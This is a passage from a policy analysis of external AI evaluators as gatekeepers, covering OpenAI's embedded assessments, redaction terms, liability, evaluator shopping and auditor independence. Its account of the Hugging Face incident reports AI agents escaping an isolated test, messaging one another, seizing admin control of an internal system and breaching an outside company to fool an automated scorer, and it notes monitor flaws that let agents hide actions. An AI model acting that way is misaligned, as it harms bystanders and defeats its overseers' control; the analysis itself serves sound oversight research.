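#### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a stricter rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. To publish this, Apollo would need either a statement from OpenAI or other evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

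Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That category could be very wide, since most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

These terms are still better than the ones evaluators accepted a few months earlier. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could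 not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

#### Who can act on a finding

The terms Transluce describes don't require OpenAI to wait for a finding before it continues training or releases a model, and nothing reported about the other three arrangements suggests that those evaluators can make a developer wait. The closest thing to such a power is Transluce's ability to take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

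This could matter a great deal, because OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Transluce has no such power, but an alarming report from it might persuade the committee to delay a release. In that case the committee would be withholding approval and Transluce would be advising it. If the committee read the report and did nothing, a court that held Transluce liable for the release would be penalising Transluce for the committee's decision.

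#### The dispute over access

Most of the criticism has been about access. In September, Altman said that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

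Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the complaint. Transluce, for example, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

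OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learned informally. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme is worthwhile and that OpenAI began it voluntarily, but he considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge.

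The terms fall short of the pledge, as the critics say, but better access would mainly help evaluators detect danger. Most employees cannot stop a release, so an evaluator with the same access would still have to persuade someone more senior.

Evaluators have asked for much more access, but not for a veto. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions. It asks developers to choose independent evaluators, embed several with different expertise, let them publish after limited and temporary redactions, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. It also asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards. If OpenAI met all these conditions, its evaluators would find more and the public would learn more, but OpenAI could still release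 a model over the evaluators' objections.

### Do government testers have more power?

The main government testers have no formal power to stop a release. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with developers, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both bodies "voluntary".

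That post also shows how useful government testing can be. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and kept testing it after release. Its staff found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI cites the work as an example of government testers helping it fix vulnerabilities. The work did not delay a release, because the product the team attacked was already public.

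The limits were clearer when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testing before the release had found a weakness in the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, which OpenAI said it had dealt with. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing tests by outsiders it had recruited. If OpenAI had needed the institute's approval, it would have had to wait until the institute could complete its tests.

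Government testers have one advantage over a nonprofit. They can warn ministers, security agencies and the officials who buy AI for the government, all of whom a developer may not want to offend. Depending on the country's laws, some of those officials may also have legal powers over a model. A developer might therefore respond more readily to a private warning from CAISI than to a public one from METR. But the outcome would depend on whether other officials supported the tester, and they might not if the government wanted its developers to move quickly. If the tester kept its results confidential, the public could not press the government to act.

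### A damaging report as a partial veto

An evaluator with no formal power to forbid a release might still have something close to a veto. If a developer expects the evaluator's report to drive away customers, alarm investors or attract prosecutors, it may fix the model before releasing it.

How well this works depends on the size of the threat. Suppose a developer would lose $400 million by delaying a model for two months. If it releases the model on time, there is an 80% chance that a convincing report will reach the public. There is then a 5% chance that customers or officials react strongly enough to cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss from releasing is $200 million (0.8 × 0.05 × $5 billion), so a developer that cared only about money would go ahead. The figures are invented, but small changes to them reverse the decision:

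| Situation | Chance that a convincing report appears | Chance of a strong reaction | Expected loss from releasing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.05 | $200M | Release |
| Customers and officials pay more attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | $800M | Delay |
| The same, but redactions remove key evidence | 0.3 | 0.2 | $300M | Release |

The developer has to be able to avoid the $5 billion loss by waiting. If the evaluator would publish the same damaging report whatever the developer did, much of the harm to the developer's reputation would happen anyway, and waiting would save little. The threat works best when the evaluator will retest a fixed model and report that the problem is gone.

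The evaluator must also be free to publish its results while they can still affect the release decision. Under the November agreements, Transluce cannot publish results on a model that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes every model before its release. Transluce could warn the board's committee before release, but it could warn the public only afterward. OpenAI might still hold a model back if it expected that Transluce would be allowed to publish a bad report after release.

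Periodic reports have a similar problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, not tied to releases. Such a report can change how the public and governments see a company, but it may appear months before or after the company decides whether to release any particular model.

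Evaluators can avoid these restrictions by working without the developer. METR did not need permission to publish its results on DeepSeek's models, but it could test them only because DeepSeek had released them. To test a model before release, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, and developers have so far given it in return for some control over what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators that could warn of a problem before release are therefore usually less free to do so publicly than those that test released models.

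Somebody must also be able to act on the report. Customers can if the danger affects them and they have a comparable model to switch to. Prosecutors and regulators can if the developer may have broken a law. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He cited 80 incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer facing such a lawsuit has good reason to fear another bad report. But California sued over incidents that had already happened. An evaluator's warning about an unreleased model would usually concern harm that had not yet occurred, so a prosecutor would find it harder to build a case on the warning.

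A warning could also increase the developer's own liability. If a released model caused the harm that an evaluator had predicted, victims could use the evaluator's report as evidence that the developer had known of the danger. This risk would do more to deter a developer that expected to survive the lawsuit than one already facing more liability than it could pay.

Making evaluators liable could strengthen the partial veto or weaken it. An evaluator that might have to pay damages for missing a danger would have more reason to publish a warning, even at the risk of losing the developer's cooperation. It would also have a reason to warn about nearly every model, since a warning would help protect it in court. If every release carried a warning, customers and officials would soon stop reacting to them.

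Even a credible and timely report has most effect on a developer that values its reputation, has customers who could leave and expects to be in business for years. A developer that is short of money, or convinced that it must release before a rival, may accept the damage to its reputation and release anyway. Kraakman required that gatekeepers be able to prevent misconduct whatever the wrongdoer prefers, but an evaluator that can only threaten bad publicity has the least power over the developers that most want to release.

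## Does a test before release come early enough?

A gatekeeper controls a particular step. An underwriter who refuses to take part in a share offering can stop the sale, and since investors lose money only after they buy, the refusal comes in time to protect them. For AI, that step is usually the model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that makers of cars and children's toys also test before selling, which makes sense when the main danger is to the people who use the product. But an AI model can do damage before release, while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally.

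### Harm before release

METR describes three ways this could happen. A thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Employees could misuse the model. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging the company's research or copying itself to outside computers.

Theft is especially hard to guard against with a later test. A developer can keep its staff from misusing a model by stopping them from using it, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the developer stores them.

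Employees may also have access to more dangerous versions than the public gets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often test models without the safeguards that public versions would have. The models also help build their successors. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of its code, so a model could interfere with later models by hiding errors in the code that researchers use for experiments.

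In January 2025 METR's argument was mostly a forecast. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company during an internal test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents running on these models got around the isolation and reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

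Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The prototype caused most of the damage.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

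The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and said it had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later and told Hugging Face on July 20.

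The harm was far less serious than a pandemic or a failed power grid. OpenAI could presumably afford to compensate Hugging Face, so ordinary liability might be enough for harm of this size. But Hugging Face had no part in the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

### What could an evaluator have known?

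Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three general reasons why such tests are insufficient. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment. Many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as well as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

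Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the earlier assessments itself, but the facts support the conclusion. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, so it would never have had a test before release. GPT-5.6 Sol did have one. Apollo dates its assessment of that model July 9, the day after the agents reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developer) than the models it was compared with.

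That finding could be correct, but the incident also depended on missing safeguards, impossible tasks and a flaw in OpenAI's isolation. Someone testing the finished model might not see any of these. OpenAI reports that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal alerts could have seen trouble coming:

| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI |
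|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed at about that time. |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were misusing an internal system. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| July 5 | Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of that system. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs. |
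| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents used a different weakness to reach the internet. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

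An outsider with the same access might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had much of the evidence and let the tests continue. An outsider might have been more suspicious or might have agreed with them, but even a suspicious outsider could not have stopped the tests alone.

The outsiders who did investigate, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, came afterwards. They first arrived on July 29 and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded the incidents during training in May. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such events, in which outsiders could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could help prevent the next incident and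 might help a court decide who was at fault.

### When the evaluator's own test causes harm

Outside testing can itself go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found models going beyond a test's intended limits. In one case, a test environment built by the evaluator Irregular was supposed to be isolated but was connected to the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which the model then attacked. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from outside evaluators' test environments. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario.

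A victim of such an accident could sue the evaluator under ordinary negligence law, without a theory of gatekeeper liability, because an evaluator that carelessly connects a test to the internet has helped to cause the harm. Liability could work well here because the evaluator controls its test environment and can make it safer without the developer's permission.

### Liability for harm that a refusal cannot stop

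An evaluator hired only to test a model before release has no control over the developer's earlier work. Suppose Apollo had objected to GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 and OpenAI had postponed the release. The internal tests would have continued, and the agents could still have attacked Hugging Face. If a court had then made Apollo pay for Hugging Face's losses, it would have penalised Apollo for harm that Apollo could not have prevented by refusing approval.

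The threat of such a penalty might lead an evaluator to ask to start earlier, but the developer could refuse. The evaluator could more easily protect itself by excluding the developer's internal tests from its contract or by declining the work.

Internal deployment also weakens the effect of an evaluator's refusal, because a developer that cannot release a model can still use it to write software, run experiments and help train the next model. In the earlier example, legally required approval was worth $300 million to a developer. If the developer could get $200 million of that value by using the model internally, approval for release would be worth only $100 million. The developer would then have less reason to fix the model to satisfy the evaluator, and might keep using the unfixed version internally for longer.

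Keeping a model for internal use may be growing more valuable to developers. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months. Outsiders may also know nothing about such a model, in which case they cannot press the developer to stop using it.

Requiring approval before release can still have some influence on what a developer does earlier, if the developer knows the conditions for approval in advance. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that developers keep a record of the problems they see during training and how they respond, and share it with an outside reviewer. An evaluator could refuse to approve a model if the record showed that the developer had ignored serious warnings. A developer that needed the approval would then have a reason to respond to warnings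 when they first appeared.

But this would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, which needed no approval for release. To cover such models, an evaluator would need the power to delay the developer's other products because of how the developer had handled the prototype. The evaluator would also depend on the developer to keep an honest record.

### Other places for a gate

Evaluators could instead act as gatekeepers at an earlier step, or at several. At each step, the evaluator would have to control something the developer needed to continue.

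| Step | What the evaluator would have to withhold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Permission to train, or the computing power | The model does not exist yet |
| Start of internal deployment | Permission to give staff or AI agents access | Dangerous tests may come first |
| Continued operation | Renewal of permission to train, test or use the model | The evaluator must be present all the time |

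Before a training run starts, an evaluator can examine only the developer's plans. METR recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. An evaluator could check the forecast and the company's security against theft. But forecasts can be wrong, and refusing to approve a harmless run could cost the developer a great deal. Today's evaluators also do not control the computing power that a developer trains on.

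A second check could take place during the training run. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing a model at various points, including when it exceeds the previous best results on general benchmarks. Apollo's proposed assessments would examine unfinished versions of a model, its training data and the developer's decisions. Apollo expects them not to delay releases, because they can be done during training. This makes them easier for a developer to accept, but an assessment that can never delay a release only provides information.

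The start of internal deployment looks like a more natural place for a gate, because by then there is a model to test. METR recommends, at minimum, testing for dangerous abilities before a model goes into widespread internal use. But such a test can itself be dangerous, and the Hugging Face incident happened during one. A developer cannot measure a model's most dangerous abilities without running it, so an evaluator would first have to approve the test environment, checking how well it is isolated, who watches the agents and who can stop them. The rule would also have to define when internal deployment begins, or a developer could describe months of use by its researchers as testing.

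Permission to continue operating would be the most demanding of the three. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues development:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
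- The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo presents these as claims for an evaluator to check. The check would become a gate if the developer had to stop whenever the evaluator could not confirm them.

OpenAI's pause in early July shows how this might have worked. By July 5, six days before the attack on Hugging Face, the company knew that agents had taken control of an internal system. If OpenAI had needed an evaluator's consent to resume the tests on July 7, a refusal could have prevented the attack. Liability would have given the evaluator a reason to look harder before agreeing. The evaluator might still have agreed, because OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. The agents later found another. Requiring consent would also have a serious drawback, because developers run experiments constantly and an evaluator that feared damages might stop many harmless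 ones.

OpenAI's embedded assessments cover training and internal use, but nothing reported about them suggests that the evaluators can make the company stop either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### Why release still matters

Release is still the most important point at which to prevent misuse by outsiders. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by users and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Before release, only a company's staff and a few partners can use a model, and the company can watch them fairly closely. Afterwards, millions of people may have access, and if the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

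If the main fear is that an outsider will use a model to make a pathogen, an evaluator that could block the model's release would prevent most of the danger, even if it started work only in the final weeks before release. It would not stop an outsider from stealing the model before then. It would also offer much less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, and none against a model that the developer never plans to release.

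## Can a developer switch to a more lenient evaluator?

If a law required an evaluator's approval before release, a developer refused by one evaluator could look for another that would approve. Kraakman had this problem in mind when he required gatekeepers to be effective regardless of the wrongdoer's market alternatives. The problem also exists on a smaller scale while testing is voluntary. A developer that wants an outside test to support its safety claims will find a lenient evaluator more convenient, as long as outsiders can't tell how lenient it is.

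A developer can replace a strict evaluator in three ways:

- choose a lenient evaluator at the outset;
- drop a strict evaluator after a bad result;
- keep a strict evaluator but narrow what it may examine.

Outsiders can most easily notice a switch when a developer drops an evaluator. METR lists the models it has tested in partnership with developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If either company's next model were missing from the list, outsiders could ask why, although METR might have been too busy to test it.

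If a developer chooses a lenient evaluator from the start, there is no refusal for outsiders to discover. A developer can also have several evaluators test a model privately and publish only the result it likes. In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, announced that it would develop tests with the US government's AI safety institute. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This choice makes testing less risky, so more developers may try it, but it also lets them withhold bad results.

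A developer can also keep a strict evaluator but narrow what it examines, which is harder to notice than a switch because the evaluator's name stays on the work. OpenAI's November agreement with METR has a narrower scope than METR proposed, and OpenAI also set the period that outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face incident. Limited staff time or security could explain both decisions, so neither shows that OpenAI was trying to avoid a bad finding. But a reader who trusts METR may assume that it looked at everything important. METR kept editorial control over its May 2026 risk report, but such control protects only what an evaluator writes about the material it has seen and doesn't give it access to more.

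### The odds of getting one approval

Suppose each of five evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer needs only one approval and may try all five, the chance that every evaluator refuses is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the developer has a 41% chance of getting an approval. If the same five evaluators must all approve, the chance falls to 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

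Real evaluators probably make correlated errors. They may use similar methods, and the developer may withhold the same information from all of them. A model that hides an ability from one evaluator's tests could well hide it from another's.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that no current test would reveal the model's danger, in which case all five evaluators approve it. Each evaluator's total error rate stays at 10% if it also has about a 5.3% chance of independently missing a detectable danger (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The table compares this case with fully independent and fully shared errors.

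| How the evaluators' errors are related | Dangerous model gets at least one approval | Dangerous model gets all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| About half of each evaluator's errors are shared | 27.5% | 5% |
| Completely shared | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors make shopping around less useful to the developer, because if one evaluator refuses, the others are more likely to refuse too. They also make unanimous approval much less reassuring. If half the errors are shared, the chance that all five evaluators approve a dangerous model is about 5,000 times higher than if the errors are independent.

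The example also assumes that the evaluators are equally strict. If four of them wrongly approved 5% of the time and the fifth 30%, the average would still be 10%. A developer that knew which evaluator was the most lenient could apply to that one first and have a 30% chance of approval on its first attempt, with no refusals to explain later.

Requiring unanimous approval would also block many harmless models. If each evaluator had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, that model would get all five approvals only 59% of the time. If three approvals out of five were enough, a dangerous model would pass about 0.9% of the time, and a safe one would be refused about as often. Both error rates would be higher if the evaluators tended to make the same mistakes.

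A less burdensome remedy is to make developers disclose every evaluator they approached and what each one concluded. A regulator that saw four refusals and one approval would have good reason to be suspicious. Developers would also need to state which version of the model each evaluator tested, because some second attempts are legitimate. A developer that fixes a problem and then asks for a new test is presumably doing what the first evaluator wanted.

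### A small industry that depends on developers

There may not be five competent evaluators for some dangers. In March 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR, which then had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. The industry has grown since. OpenAI's embedded assessments involve four organisations, and Anthropic's partnership with Accenture brings in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework defined four levels of assurance that an audit could provide.

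These organisations have different specialities, so a developer that wanted to replace one of them might have only two or three plausible candidates.

Funding for AI evaluators is growing quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Vals would need different skills to test for catastrophic risks, but its growth shows that investors think evaluation can be profitable.

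METR still takes no fees, even for its work on the Hugging Face incident, though its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have let it use their models for free. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly. According to CNBC, Anthropic justified this by saying the work was important and urgent, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

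Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's dependence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate control over a test's design from control over the money, computing power and model access the test needs. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence.

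Most of those projects had far less money than METR and studied different questions, so the finding does not measure METR's independence. But the distinction still applies. With $71 million in commitments, METR could keep paying its staff if OpenAI were displeased with a report, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to test the company's next model before release. Adan and colleagues also cite earlier work on how researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that could end their access.

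Existing evaluators have some protection because there are few of them. A developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find another evaluator with a comparable record, and outsiders would probably notice the change. METR also works with rival companies, so it would still have models to test if it lost one of them. But the shortage of evaluators gives them leverage only over developers that need an evaluator.

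Evaluators may not stay scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital" into evaluation. Laws that require outside audits would also increase demand. More evaluators could provide more expertise and testing time, but they could also give a developer more alternatives after a refusal.

Some supporters of licensed private regulation think competition among verifiers would improve testing by giving them a reason to keep their technical standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. The objection seems right unless the government can detect lax testing and revoke licences for it, because verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a quick approval to a thorough test. Freedman, whose organisation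 drafted one version of the proposal, partly agrees. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

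Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

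OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement did not say what the further breach was. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

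The public evidence doesn't show who is right. If the Journal's sources are correct, both sides agree that the dispute involved contact with outsiders but disagree about whether that contact was improper. An employer can have good reasons to punish leaks, but a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same reasons.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI announced METR's embedded assessment, so it did not cut off the relationship. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to judge. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is an interested party relaying what others told him. Still, even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who do not know what their colleagues did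 wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. An evaluator's access could then shrink without any change to its contract. Written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this risk and make real leaks easier to prove.

### Would reputation make an evaluator refuse?

Evaluators sometimes withhold an assessment even when they face no threat of liability. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because its evidence was too weak. Reputation was plausibly part of the reason, since people would put little trust in Apollo's assessments if they thought it based them on weak evidence.

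Concern for reputation restrains a new evaluator less than an established one, because the new evaluator has less future income to lose. As a made-up example, suppose approving a doubtful model would win an evaluator a $3 million contract, with a 10% chance that outsiders later discover the approval was careless. An established evaluator that would then lose $100 million of future income has an expected loss of $10 million, so it refuses. A start-up that would lose only $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000, so it approves. Langenbucher makes the same argument about new AI auditors, for whom "it might be rational to be a captured, rather than a strict auditor". She expects some newcomers to work especially hard to build a good reputation, and others to compete by issuing overly positive certificates.

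Langenbucher notes that established firms can bring a reputation from other work, such as financial auditing, but may also sell consulting to the companies they audit, which creates a conflict of interest. However, she cites Kraakman's argument that large audit firms are harder to corrupt because their members share income and liability, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others.

An evaluator's reputation also depends on who is judging it. METR needs donors and researchers to believe its results, and they presumably value strictness, whereas a commercial evaluator needs to be hired by developers, who may value speed and discretion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC what an auditor might worry about after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless evaluator might approve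 dangerous models for years before one of them caused visible harm. The 10% chance of exposure in the example may therefore be too high.

Liability would make carelessness more expensive, but mainly for evaluators with substantial assets. A start-up with $2 million in assets couldn't pay a larger claim in full, and even METR's $71 million is less than 0.01% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. Liability might therefore deter the most lenient evaluators least. It could even send developers to them if it led better-funded evaluators to refuse more often or charge more.

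### Conditions for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter defines an independent evaluator as one that leading AI companies do not own or govern, that has no other significant commercial business with them, and whose payment does not depend on its findings. The evaluator should also have funding it can count on after an unflattering report.

A developer can own part of an evaluator. In June 2025, four months after Scale announced its work with the American institute, Meta bought 49% of the company. Meta trains its own advanced models, so a rival might hesitate to give Scale access to an unreleased model, and outsiders might doubt Scale's evaluation of a Meta model. An acquisition could also remove a strict evaluator from the market without any developer dismissing it.

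A large consulting firm would find it hard to meet the condition about other business, because it may want to sell several services to the same developer. A nonprofit with multi-year grants can secure steady funding more easily than a start-up that depends on contracts. The evaluators have an interest in conditions like these, which would protect their income and access. According to NPR, the Forum's chair is also head of governance at Transluce, which now works inside OpenAI. But the letter's signatories include many academics who don't run evaluation companies, and the conditions on ownership and contingent pay would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

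The letter also asks developers to let their embedded evaluators explain where they disagree. The developer would still choose all the evaluators, but this would make a lenient one easier to spot, since its conclusions would appear next to those of stricter ones.

### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else makes the choice. Factories there had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and they normally chose and paid those auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. About half continued under the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

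- Assignment. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Payment. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish them.
- Checking. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- Accuracy bonuses. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing or adjusting the numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences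 between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement, because the same plants received all of them. But it is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can give badly wrong reports even when the law requires the audit. It also shows that better incentives can correct much of the problem without making auditors liable to victims.

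That lesson probably also applies to commercial AI evaluators, which have a similar reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. It applies less clearly to METR, which depends on developers for access but not for income.

Several features of the Gujarat system have no close equivalent in AI. Pollution has a numerical legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney. Two competent teams testing the same AI model could reach different conclusions because one was better at drawing out its abilities, so a disagreement would not prove that either had been careless. The developer would also have to give the second team access to the model. In Gujarat, the state's pollution regulator could punish violations and even order a plant to close, which gave factories reason to care about an honest report, but an honest report on an AI model might have no such consequence.

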